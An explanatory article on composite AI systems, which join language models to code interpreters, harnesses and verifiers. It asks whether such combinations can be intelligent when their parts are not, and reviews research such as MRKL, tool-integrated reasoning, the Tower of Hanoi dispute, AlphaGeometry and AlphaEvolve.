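# Composite AI systems: whether language models, code execution and tools can act intelligently together when no single part is intelligent

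## What composite AI systems are and what the question asks

A composite AI system is one or more language models working with other programs as a single unit. A language model is a neural network that developers train to continue text. It can answer questions in ordinary language, write computer code and write requests to other programs. Coding assistants that run their own code, research assistants that search the web and programs that look for mathematical proofs are mostly composite systems. They raise the old question of whether a combination can be intelligent when no single part of it is.

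### One question about a spreadsheet

Suppose a shop owner uploads a spreadsheet with 40,000 orders and asks in which month refunds took the largest share of sales. The language model cannot open the file itself. It writes a few lines of Python to open the file and print the column names, and another program runs them and sends back the names as text. The model then writes code to add up refunds and sales for each month and divide refunds by sales. This code fails because some amounts include a currency sign, so Python treats them as text. After receiving the error message, the model writes a new version that removes the sign. This version outputs "March, 8.4 per cent", and the model tells the owner that the answer is March.

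The model never received the 40,000 rows, and the program that did the arithmetic had no information about what the owner wanted. That program is a code interpreter, a tool that runs code written by the model and returns the output to the model. A tool is any program outside the model that the model can call, such as a search engine or a theorem prover.

The harness is the software between the model and its tools. It supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory, retries and control loop. Many writers call it a scaffold. Some use "scaffold" for what developers put together before a run and "harness" for what executes the run. However, *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) uses one word for both, because running systems keep rebuilding the part prepared beforehand.

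*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that the harness runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools with the format for calling each, a description of the working folder and the user's message, then sends it to the model. The model outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text naming a tool and its inputs. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call. Anthropic's developer documentation describes the same process and explains that it is needed because the model cannot run code.

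Each request in Codex is independent, so the model's only information about earlier steps is the text that the harness sends back. That text grows with every step, and a run with hundreds of tool calls can exceed the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Codex then replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute and continues. If the harness drops the wrong detail at this point, the run can fail even though the model and the interpreter both worked correctly.

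The controller is the component that decides which model or tool acts next, and on what input. In the spreadsheet run, the model was the controller. In other systems, ordinary code fixes the order, for instance by always searching a document store before calling the model. A verifier, such as a test suite or a proof checker, accepts or rejects a proposed answer. The spreadsheet run had no verifier. The error message stopped one bad program, but if a program had run without errors and added up the wrong column, the owner would have received the wrong total. A verifier could have compared the monthly totals with the yearly total on the summary sheet and sent the answer back if they didn't match.

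A component is any part that a developer can remove or replace on its own: a model, a tool or a piece of the harness. Attribution means assigning each component its share of a success or failure, including the harness's share. Two probabilities help with attribution. The per-step success rate is the chance that a component gets one step of a longer task right, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct.

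### From single models to systems

Researchers proposed such systems well before they became common products. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), from the company AI21 Labs, described a router that passes each input to one of several "experts". Some experts are neural networks and others are ordinary programs, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a link to a database. Inputs that suit none of them go to a large general-purpose language model.

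Their test case was arithmetic. They tuned a language model to extract the numbers and the operation from a question and pass them to a calculator. Although they trained it only on one-digit numbers, the system correctly added numbers of up to nine digits every time. GPT-3, a language model from 2020 working without a calculator, got 80 per cent of three-digit additions right, 26 per cent of four-digit ones and 9 per cent of five-digit ones. The comparison somewhat favours the composite system, since GPT-3 had only a few examples in its prompt and no special training, and later models do far better. When the team trained the system on numerals and tested it on numbers spelled out as words, accuracy fell to 16 per cent because the model passed the wrong inputs to the calculator.

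A more abstract proposal came from Google in July 2022. *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) treats a composite system as a program whose variables are pieces of text, some sampled from a language model. The program can also include calls to a calculator or a browser, and a second model that judges the first one's reasoning. In the paper's own modest experiment, one model played both sides of Twenty Questions and guessed the hidden concept in 29 per cent of the tasks. The paper also cites an earlier system, Socratic models, which chains models for different media to handle tasks for which no single model existed.

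The idea got its usual name in February 2024, when Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues published the essay *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems* on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory. The essay defines a compound AI system as one that handles a task using several interacting components, such as repeated calls to models, retrievers (programs that fetch relevant documents) or other tools. A model on its own is a statistical model, for example one that predicts the next piece of text. The essay's examples include AlphaCode 2, which generates up to a million candidate programs for one problem and filters them, and AlphaGeometry, which joins a language model to a symbolic geometry solver. In another example, Google's Gemini scored 90.0 per cent on a well-known knowledge test when the system drew 32 answers and returned the most common one if enough of them agreed, against 83.7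 per cent with simpler prompting. The Gemini system uses only one model, called many times, and a rule for counting its answers, with no other tools.

*From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025, revised 2026) traces the term to this essay and writes such a system as a function f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the set of other components and D the design that connects them. The notation is loose, but D matters because two systems with identical models and tools can differ in D alone, and somebody has to supply it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division, defining an agent based on language models as a model layer, which can hold several models at once, plus a harness.

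### Three senses of "intelligent"

People who argue about whether a composite system is intelligent often mean different things by "intelligent". In the performance sense, a system is intelligent if it succeeds at a wide range of tasks. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) discusses two definitions of this kind. Marvin Minsky described the aim of AI in 1968 as building machines that can do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across many environments.

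Chollet thinks that this measures the wrong thing. An engineer can write a program that solves a particular IQ test, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark Chollet introduced in that paper, says that unlimited built-in knowledge or training data lets developers "buy" skill for a system. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks. The measure accounts for the knowledge the system started with, the experience it needed, and how much the new tasks differ from anything it had met before. If two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million, the first is more intelligent by this measure. In this learning sense, intelligence means acquiring new skills efficiently on tasks that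 neither the system nor its designers prepared for.

Intelligence in the understanding sense requires a system to grasp what its symbols and actions mean, beyond producing the right output. One of Chollet's epigraphs comes from Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that machines might do some things as well as people or better, but would fail at others, and that these failures would reveal that they acted from the arrangement of their organs and without understanding. He did not say what to conclude about a machine whose failures became hard to find.

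Whether the spreadsheet run shows intelligence arising from unintelligent parts depends on the sense of "intelligent". In the performance sense, the whole system did better than either the model or the interpreter could have done alone. But if the model is a leading one from 2026, it can write, translate, explain and program without tools, so it is hard to maintain that no part was intelligent. In this sense, the question remains only for systems built from small or narrow parts.

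In the learning sense, neither part learned anything, because the interpreter is a fixed program and the run did not change the model's weights (the numbers that training sets inside a network). But if the harness saves the working code and reuses it next month, the composite system has gained a skill, which it keeps outside the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews many systems that store memories and procedures in this way. The skill in this example probably doesn't count for much on Chollet's measure, because spreadsheets are the kind of task that designers prepare for.

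The owner got a correct answer, but the run doesn't show whether anything in it understood what a refund is. Minsky argued that a mind can consist of agents that are themselves mindless. Critics reply that combining symbol-handling parts doesn't produce meaning, however well the combined system performs.

### Where to cut the system

Whether any part of a system is intelligent depends on what counts as a part. A single weight in a neural network is a number, and an artificial neuron does little more than add up weighted inputs and pass on a result. Nobody thinks either is intelligent in any of the three senses. So anyone who treats weights or neurons as the parts, and accepts that some network is intelligent, already accepts that unintelligent parts can make up an intelligent whole. The same is true of anyone who accepts that brains are intelligent and single nerve cells are not.

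The disputed question concerns larger parts, namely whole models and whole programs, which developers can swap in and out. The boundaries between these parts can still be unclear. Gertler and colleagues place the model's weights and the files it works on outside the harness, but concede that the line is not always sharp, because developers train some models together with a particular harness. This training builds the harness's ways of working into the weights. Commercial services also blur the line. Anthropic runs some tools, including code execution and web search, on its own servers and returns the results to the customer's program, so what a customer calls "the model" may already be a composite system.

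The boundary of a system can also include people. Chollet separates tasks that are new to a system from tasks that are new to both the system and its developer, and notes that the two tests become one if the developer counts as part of the system. The choice of boundary matters for tools too. A Python interpreter with its standard libraries contains decades of human work on algorithms. If it counts as part of the system, the system's competence at sorting or statistics is its own, but if it counts as borrowed equipment, that competence belongs largely to the programmers who wrote it. Zhou and colleagues treat the line between agent and environment as a design choice, judged by how reliable the resulting system is. That is probably enough for an engineer, but it doesn't settle who deserves credit for the system's competence.

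### Three claims that sound alike

The modest claim is that a whole can do something that none of its parts can do. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, writes in *LLMs as Parts of Systems* that "a good system can do things that no component can do alone." In his example, a language model that miscounts the letter r in a word can still write one line of Python that counts it correctly. The model can take a question in English, which the line of Python cannot, and the Python does the counting. The claim is true, but it is also true of a bicycle, which does what no wheel can do and which people do not call intelligent. Brooker adds that a better model could do the counting unaided, at roughly a million times the cost per example, so which tasks are beyond the parts depends on which model is in the system and how much its owner will spend.

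The claim that a whole can be general when none of its parts is general is much more ambitious than the modest claim, and neither implies the other. Brooker's letter counter fits the modest claim but is extremely narrow. Conversely, a router in front of a thousand narrow experts might cover an enormous range even though a single expert handles each task. But the router has to interpret every kind of request, so it may itself be general. The MRKL design has a second general part, the large language model that receives whatever the experts cannot handle.

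*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that breadth gained from tools is partly an illusion. It scores AI systems on ten abilities that psychologists test in people, from reasoning to memory, with a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-5, a leading model that year, scored 57 per cent overall and zero on storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues count search tools and very long prompts as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a weakness and give a brittle impression of generality. A defender of composite systems can answer that people use tools too, such as notebooks. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a shopping list, which turns a hard task of recall into an easy one of recognition without enlarging anyone's memory. The two sides agree on what the tool does but disagree about whether the result counts as the system's own ability.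 Experiments can test the charge of brittleness, however. Hendrycks and colleagues expect long prompts to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, and researchers can test whether a composite system with a good external memory copes with such tasks.

The strongest claim is that a system can be capable even though every part of it is weak. Evidence for this has to come from systems whose models would fail badly at the task alone and whose tools do only simple things. A frontier model with a code interpreter doesn't count, however well the pair performs, because the model is a strong part. One reason to take the claim seriously is what Gertler and colleagues call enveloping, which means reshaping a machine's surroundings so that limited intelligence is enough. A dishwasher cleans plates without any skill at handling crockery because its makers built a box in which spraying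 hot water works. If a harness can do the same for a weak model, the system may be very capable within the conditions the harness creates, and the most intelligent contributor may be the person who designed the harness.

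## Handing computation to a code interpreter

A language model joined to a code interpreter is about the simplest composite AI system, so it is a good case for seeing what each component contributes. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) includes a model's work on a competition problem that shows how the two divide the work. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, and all its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), with neither number above 100, for which such a polygon exists.

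The model first turned the problem into a program. Each side spans an angle at the centre of the circle, and the angles must add up to a full turn. Writing x for a/(a + b), the model reduced this to the equation m·arcsin(x/2) + n·arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π. It had no formula for the solutions, so it wrote about 25 lines of Python to test each of the 10,000 pairs for a solution with x between 0 and 1. The interpreter ran the program and returned 940. The model then had to interpret the output, which here meant giving 940 as its answer.

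As in the spreadsheet example, a program can run without errors and still give a wrong answer. The polygon program subtracts π from the left side of the equation and checks whether the result changes sign between the two ends of an interval. It would therefore miss a pair for which the curve crosses zero twice within the interval. The model based its answer on the program's number without discussing this possibility.

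*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of loop as Codex's, in which each output is added to the prompt for the next turn. All the randomness in this process comes from the model, unless the program itself draws random numbers.

### From prompting to training

The method began as a prompting technique. In 2022, PAL and Program of Thoughts prompted models to write their reasoning as programs, which an interpreter ran to compute the answers. In 2023, Toolformer trained a model to decide when to call a tool and with what input. Since 2025, projects such as ReTool and ToRL have used reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems with a live interpreter, and training makes the behavior that led to correct answers more likely.

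Payoungkhamdee and colleagues describe the two phases that current training usually has. In the first, the model learns from example transcripts that contain text, code and interpreter outputs. The training objective skips the outputs, so the model learns to write code but not to imitate the interpreter. In the second, the model makes several attempts at each problem and receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Training then favours the attempts that score above the average for that problem. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, the model has to learn for itself when code is useful.

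*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) uses a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that keeps variables, imported libraries and intermediate results between calls, so a model can inspect and extend an earlier computation. Older set-ups made it start again from nothing. Using an interpreter well over repeated calls seems to involve particular habits. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found that stronger models more often checked intermediate results, revised failed attempts and worked backward from the goal. Adding these habits to the training examples improved two of the three models they trained but made the third, Qwen3-8B, worse.

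### Writing code and running it

A model that uses an interpreter writes its reasoning as code instead of plain language, and another program runs that code. Either change could explain the better results. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* by comparing three conditions. In the first, the model reasoned in plain language. In the second, it wrote a Python program and worked out the program's output itself, in text. In the third, Python ran that same program.

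The main experiment tested six models, none of them frontier models, on 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of algorithmic task, including arithmetic, sorting and route planning. The team also tested two stronger models on a smaller set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Models | Plain language | Code simulated by the model | Code run in Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, pooled | 17.2 | 17.4 | 48.8 |
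| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 54.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7 | 73.4 | 77.5 |

Writing code barely helped the six models unless Python ran it. In the last two conditions, the model simulated a program and Python ran the same one, so Tong and colleagues could also compare the results case by case. Python succeeded where the model's simulation failed in 33.1 per cent of cases, and the reverse happened in 1.6 per cent. These figures imply that a model simulating a correct program got the wrong answer about two times in three.

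The advantage was smaller for the stronger models, about 11 points over plain language for GPT-5.4. The three percentages in the Opus row are hard to compare because they cover 330, 158 and 138 answers, and the problems behind them may differ in difficulty. Opus is the only model for which simulated code seems to do much better than plain language, so the finding that code alone adds nothing may not hold for stronger models. Some groups of tasks, including one that contains sorting, scored zero in all three conditions for the six models. Python sorts a list in one line, so the cause may lie in how the benchmark poses or marks those tasks.

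When an interpreter executes a program exactly, most remaining errors come from the program itself. Of the failed runs Tong and colleagues analysed, 70 per cent finished normally but returned a wrong answer. The others had syntax errors, crashed or ran out of time. *E-Bench* (2026), which tests tool use in realistic product settings, found a similar pattern across 11 models. Code execution helped most with filtering on several conditions, collecting complete data and adding up results. It helped less when a task depended on choosing the right threshold or carrying the right item from one step to the next.

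The model can also fail when it uses the result. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) examined models predicting what a piece of code would return. Giving them a calculation tool fixed 58 per cent of the failures it classed as computation errors. In some of the other cases, the model had also mishandled a loop or a branch, so correcting the calculation was not enough. Sometimes a model made a new mistake after receiving the correct result.

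### What the tool puts within reach

All of this concerns how often a system succeeds. Lin and Xu make a stronger claim, that an interpreter lets a system reach solutions that the model alone cannot. They start from the support of a model, which is the set of all outputs y that the model can produce for a prompt x with non-zero probability:

supp(p) = { y : p(y | x) > 0 }

An output here means the whole transcript of an attempt, including any tool calls and their results. Language models normally give every string of text some tiny probability, so the support, the set of outputs with nonzero probability, excludes very little. The main theorem therefore uses the *empirical* support, which includes only outputs whose probability is at least some threshold ε.

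Lin and Xu focus on support because of an earlier result about reinforcement learning, which they call the "invisible leash". Training that rewards correct answers can change the probabilities of a model's outputs, but it cannot add an output whose probability was zero at the start. If that limits what a text-only model can learn, a tool might remove the limit by adding text the model did not have to generate.

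Their proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that assigns each input a random string of m bits and always returns the same string for the same input. Suppose that solving a problem requires the oracle's output for x. A system with access to the oracle makes one call and copies the result. The same model without access has to guess, and guesses correctly with probability 2^−m. For a transcript y* that contains the right string,

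q(y* | x) = p(y* | x) · 2^−m

where p describes the system with the tool and q the model without it. With m = 256, the output length of the common hash function SHA-256, the factor is about 1 in 10^77. For any reasonable p one can then choose a threshold ε that lies between the two probabilities, so y* is in the empirical support of the system and outside that of the model.

The proof is sound on this point, but it has little bearing on computation. A random oracle has no rule that anyone could work out, so the same argument applies to a telephone directory, because a model that cannot look up a number has to guess it. Most programs, however, follow rules that a model could in principle work through in text.

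Lin and Xu answer this with a second argument, about how many tokens a system uses. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. Lin and Xu group transcripts into strategies, putting two transcripts in the same strategy if they carry out the same core algorithm. A strategy is in the *feasible support* of a system under a budget of B tokens if the system has a non-zero probability of producing at least one transcript that follows the strategy and uses no more than B tokens. The count includes the prompt and everything that passes to and from the tool.

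A program that loops over ten million numbers and checks each one takes a few dozen tokens, and raising the count to ten billion adds almost none. A model that writes out every check for the ten million numbers, at ten tokens each, needs 100 million tokens. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a context window of about one million tokens for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. For any token budget, there is some problem size at which the written-out checks no longer fit but the program still does. This comparison ignores running time, although a short program can run for years, and it assumes that the output returned to the model is also short.

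Both theorems concern which outputs a system can reach, not how likely it is to find them. Feasible support requires only a probability above zero, so a strategy counts even if the model would write the necessary program once in a billion attempts. The theorems also assume that a system with a tool can do everything the model could do without it, by not calling the tool. But a model whose training has made it use code at every opportunity may in practice fail at some problems that it used to solve in text.

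### A test on 512 hard problems

Lin and Xu tested the idea with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. They used reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems to train it to use a Python interpreter, then tested it on the 512 hardest problems in the Omni-MATH collection that a program could mark reliably. The system with the interpreter solved 51 per cent of these on a single attempt, against 36 per cent for a text-only baseline. With 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 82 per cent at least once (pass@256), against 68 per cent for the baseline.

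The system solved 79 problems that the baseline failed in all 256 attempts (15.4 per cent of the full set), but failed on 9 that the baseline had solved (1.8 per cent).

The interpreter also helped with problems that don't come down to heavy calculation. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate each problem from 1 (abstract, with no useful computation) to 5 (a textbook algorithm solves it). The gain was largest on the most algorithmic problems, but it was still about 9 points at pass@256 on the least algorithmic ones. Judging by the transcripts, code can help the model choose what to prove. In one problem, about the roots of two cubic equations, the model guessed a bound of √3 from a simple case, computed the roots in several other cases to test the guess, and then argued for the bound algebraically.

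The weak point of the pass@256 comparison is its baseline. Lin and Xu trained a text-only version of Qwen3-8B with the same reinforcement learning, and they report its accuracy during training and on one competition. In the pass@256 comparison, however, they label the system with the interpreter "RL trained" and the baseline only "Qwen3 8B", which suggests that the baseline was the original model without the extra training. If so, the 15.4 per cent combines the effects of the interpreter and the training, and this experiment does not show how much each contributed.

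The error may be modest at 256 attempts. Earlier studies that Lin and Xu cite found that text-only reinforcement learning raises the success rate on the first attempt, but that the original model overtakes the trained one when both get many attempts. If the same holds here, the original model would be the stronger baseline at 256 attempts, and the mixing of effects would matter mainly for the 15-point gap on single attempts. But those studies used other training runs. A clean comparison would give the text-only trained model 256 attempts at the same 512 problems, and would also test the original model with an interpreter.

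### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about models and code concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and n disks of different sizes. The disks start on the first peg, stacked from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top, and the goal is to move the whole stack to the third peg. The player moves one disk at a time, always taking the top disk of a peg, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one.

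The recursive solution for n disks moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves M(n) is therefore 2·M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2^n − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767. A program of only a few lines can print every move for any number of disks.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. The team allowed no tools and required the full list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but its accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to nearly zero on larger puzzles. Close to that point, the models also began to write less working, although they had plenty of tokens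 left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. The team concluded that these models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities beyond a certain complexity.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most, and models sometimes stopped early and wrote that the list was getting too long. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before that limit. Lawsen also showed that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Actors and their agents must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, which is impossible for six or more pairs with a three-person boat. The Apple team later restricted its analysis to smaller cases.

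Lawsen asked the models for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of asking for the moves themselves. They answered in under 5,000 tokens, with what Lawsen calls very high accuracy. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had failed at writing out the moves. Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that length could not explain the failures, since with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. They also defended the ban on tools, arguing that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so a model that produces one may only be reproducing memorized code. They compared objections to the ban to a student's complaint in an integration exam that software could give the answers instantly, when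 the teacher wants to know what the student understands.

To decide which result measures reasoning, we have to separate finding a procedure from carrying it out many times without a mistake. Apple's task requires both. Putting the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt didn't help in Apple's own experiment, which suggests that the obstacle there was carrying out the procedure. A person who understands the recursion would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 32,767 handwritten moves, and few people would take that as a failure to understand the puzzle.

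In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) make this explanation more exact. A model's attention mechanism selects the earlier text relevant to each new token. They propose that small errors in this mechanism build up over a long repetitive task until one of them changes an output. Their formula predicts accuracy from the length of the task and two fitted numbers, which represent the rate of noise and the number of plausible wrong tokens. Accuracy stays near 100 per cent for short tasks and then falls, which can look like a sudden collapse even though the mechanism has not changed.

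They tested the formula on eight kinds of task, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the tasks well, but deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. Lawsen's rough calculation used the simpler assumption that every token has the same independent chance of error, which fitted badly. If the noise account is right, more reliable execution should remove the collapse even if the model understands the puzzle no better. An interpreter makes execution more reliable, and other arrangements can too. A system that splits the puzzle into single moves and votes on each has since completed more than a million moves without an error.

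Noise over long sequences doesn't explain all of Apple's results. The models mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce the 31 moves of the five-disk tower. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. Whatever the reason, errors have little room to build up over 11 moves, so the models probably lacked a procedure for this puzzle. Lawsen did not ask them for a program that solves River Crossing, which would have been a harder test of the claim that their reasoning was intact.

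To rule out memorized answers, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) generated random puzzles for *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. Each puzzle has a hidden logical formula made of many terms. At step g, the model receives the first g terms and a new table of data, and must identify the next term. The known terms obscure the new one in the data, so the model must calculate their combined effect on every row and cancel it. This work grows with g, but a conventional program can do it efficiently.

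Without tools, the chance of finding the next term collapsed as g increased, and this happened at lower depths for small models than for frontier ones. When the models could write and run code, Koplow and colleagues saw no such collapse, even in small models. This is better evidence than the Lua function because no model could have memorised these formulas. The necessary program is still fairly simple, since it only has to cancel the known terms and find one product of inputs that fits what is left. The experiment therefore shows that models can program a procedure for an unfamiliar problem when the procedure is simple enough for them, but that they need something else to run it for many steps.

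### Right answers with weaker reasons

The polygon program from the start of this section found a number but did not fully justify it. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) argue in *From Proof to Program* that access to an interpreter makes such gaps more common. They use the term tool-induced myopia for cases where the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. It may check many cases instead of giving the proof the problem calls for, or stop as soon as the code returns a plausible answer. The term does not cover using code to evaluate a determinant within a complete derivation.

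One study collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient, and ran seven models on 1,000 of them with and without an interpreter. Average accuracy was 37.8 per cent without the interpreter and 43.3 per cent with it. Most of the gain came from o4-mini, which rose from 45.1 to 64.4 per cent, and Claude Opus 4, which rose from 28.0 to 40.5 per cent. GPT-4.1-mini did slightly worse with the interpreter.

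To compare the reasoning, they looked only at solutions with correct final answers and had GPT-5 judge which of two solutions contained fewer errors. On average, the judge chose the version without the interpreter in 52.4 per cent of comparisons, and in 56 per cent for GPT-5's own solutions. For o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, it chose the version with the interpreter more often, clearly so for Opus at 58.6 per cent. The interpreter also improved these two models' accuracy the most, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it simply makes answers more accurate and reasoning worse.

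Other measures more consistently suggest weaker explanations. All seven models left out more of the reference solution's steps when they used the interpreter, though the average difference was small (48.8 per cent of steps missing, against 46.2 without it). Arithmetic errors became rarer, while errors of logic and unsupported assumptions became more frequent in nearly all cases. The gap also widened when a model made more tool calls, but this is only a correlation, and harder problems may lead to both more calls and less complete solutions.

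Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read ten solutions per model themselves, choosing ones their measures had flagged as most suspicious, and found the pattern in 54.3 per cent of them. This confirms that the pattern exists but doesn't show how common it is, because they picked the cases most likely to have it. It is also unclear how much the models' reasoning got worse and how much they just wrote less of it down. A missing step matters to a reader who wants to check the argument, but much less to a shop owner who wants a correct total.

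Fairly light interventions reduced the pattern. With one sentence added to GPT-4.1's prompt, instructing it to treat code results only as hints and derive the solution mathematically, the judge preferred the new solutions to the old tool-assisted ones in 52.7 per cent of comparisons. Accuracy fell from 27.0 to 25.1 per cent, close to the 24.6 per cent the model achieved without any tool. Training GPT-4.1 on pairs of solutions, one with a full derivation and one that relied on the code, worked better. The judge then preferred the new solutions in 58.2 per cent of comparisons, and accuracy rose slightly to 27.6 per cent.

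## Generating candidates with a model and checking them with a program

An interpreter runs whatever program the model writes, even a wrong one. Adding a verifier lets a system get useful answers from a model that is wrong nearly all the time. The model proposes many candidate answers, the verifier rejects the bad ones, and in many systems the harness puts the remaining ones into the prompt for the next round.

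### The arithmetic of many tries

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success, which is pass@n, is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001 and n = 5,000, this comes to about 99 per cent. But only about five of the 5,000 candidates will be right, so a system that picks one at random will succeed only 0.1 per cent of the time. Voting, which the next section covers, is risky here because a common mistake can easily get more votes than a rare right answer.

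Now add a verifier that accepts every right answer and also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. The share of accepted candidates that are right is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

The verifier accepts about five right answers and 50 wrong ones, so only 9 per cent of the accepted answers are right. More tries don't raise this share, because the numbers of right and wrong answers accepted grow at the same rate. For 99 per cent of accepted answers to be right, the verifier could accept only about one in every 100,000 wrong answers. A stronger model doesn't need such an accurate verifier. If the model were right half the time, the original verifier would be enough to reach 99 per cent.

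The formula also assumes that p is the same for every problem. If p is 0.002 for half the problems and zero for the rest, the average is still 0.001, but no number of tries will solve more than half of the problems.

Feeding survivors back can matter more than the number of tries. Suppose a good solution needs ten successive improvements, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up. The chance of getting all ten in one try is 1 in 10^30. If the harness keeps each improvement and builds on it, getting all ten takes about 10,000 tries on average. This requires a verifier that gives credit for partial progress. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes two kinds of target: a program that gets the highest score from an evaluator, and a proof that a checker either accepts or rejects. Scores show partial progress directly, while a proof has to be split into lemmas to show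 it. The paper also notes that the method's main limit is that it works only in fields that have evaluators.

### AlphaGeometry

Proofs in olympiad geometry often depend on a point or circle that isn't in the problem. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, finds such additions. A symbolic engine first derives everything that follows from the figure. If the desired conclusion is not among the results, a language model proposes an extra point, and the engine tries again. The engine cannot introduce new objects itself. Because it proves every step, a useless point wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof.

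The AlphaGeometry paper, by Trinh and colleagues in *Nature*, compared several versions on 30 olympiad problems.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| Engine with AlphaGeometry's own language model | 25 |

The engine solved 14 problems alone, 18 with the hand-written rules, and 25 with AlphaGeometry's language model. With GPT-4, a far larger and more general model, in place of that language model, it solved 15. GPT-4 solved none when it had to write whole proofs by itself.

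AlphaGeometry is good evidence that weak parts can make a capable whole. Its language model was small and had learned only from artificial geometry problems, and its engine applied fixed rules. However, the combined system was as narrow as its parts, since it could only do plane geometry.

*AI for Mathematics* reports that a later system, HAGeo, reached gold-medal level without a neural network to propose constructions. It instead follows hand-written preferences for certain constructions, such as midpoints, reflections and the intersections of lines and circles. So hand-written rules could eventually replace the network, and the 2024 heuristics were probably just not very good.

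AlphaGeometry has several successors. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes a new version with a broader formal language, a faster engine, better training data, a new search method and a stronger model. With so many changes, it is hard to tell from the overall improvement how much each one helped. *GenesisGeo* (2025) mentions later work that solved all 30 problems.

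### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, searches for programs instead of proofs. A person writes most of a program, plus an evaluator that scores its output. The language model repeatedly rewrites one function, and each prompt includes some of the best earlier versions. One of the resulting programs built a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, while the largest previously known set had 496. The model's variations were usually valid code and occasionally good ideas, but it had no way to identify the good ones.

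AlphaEvolve replaced FunSearch in 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, some starting code and an evaluator. The system samples programs from its database, uses language models to modify them, compiles and scores the results, and returns only the best correct programs to the database. It also keeps separate populations and preserves programs that differ in length or complexity, to avoid getting stuck on one approach.

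According to the AlphaEvolve white paper, FunSearch needed millions of samples and did no better with larger models, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and benefits from stronger models. AlphaEvolve can also change whole files, whereas FunSearch changed a single function. In the formula above, a better model raises p, so the same result takes fewer tries.

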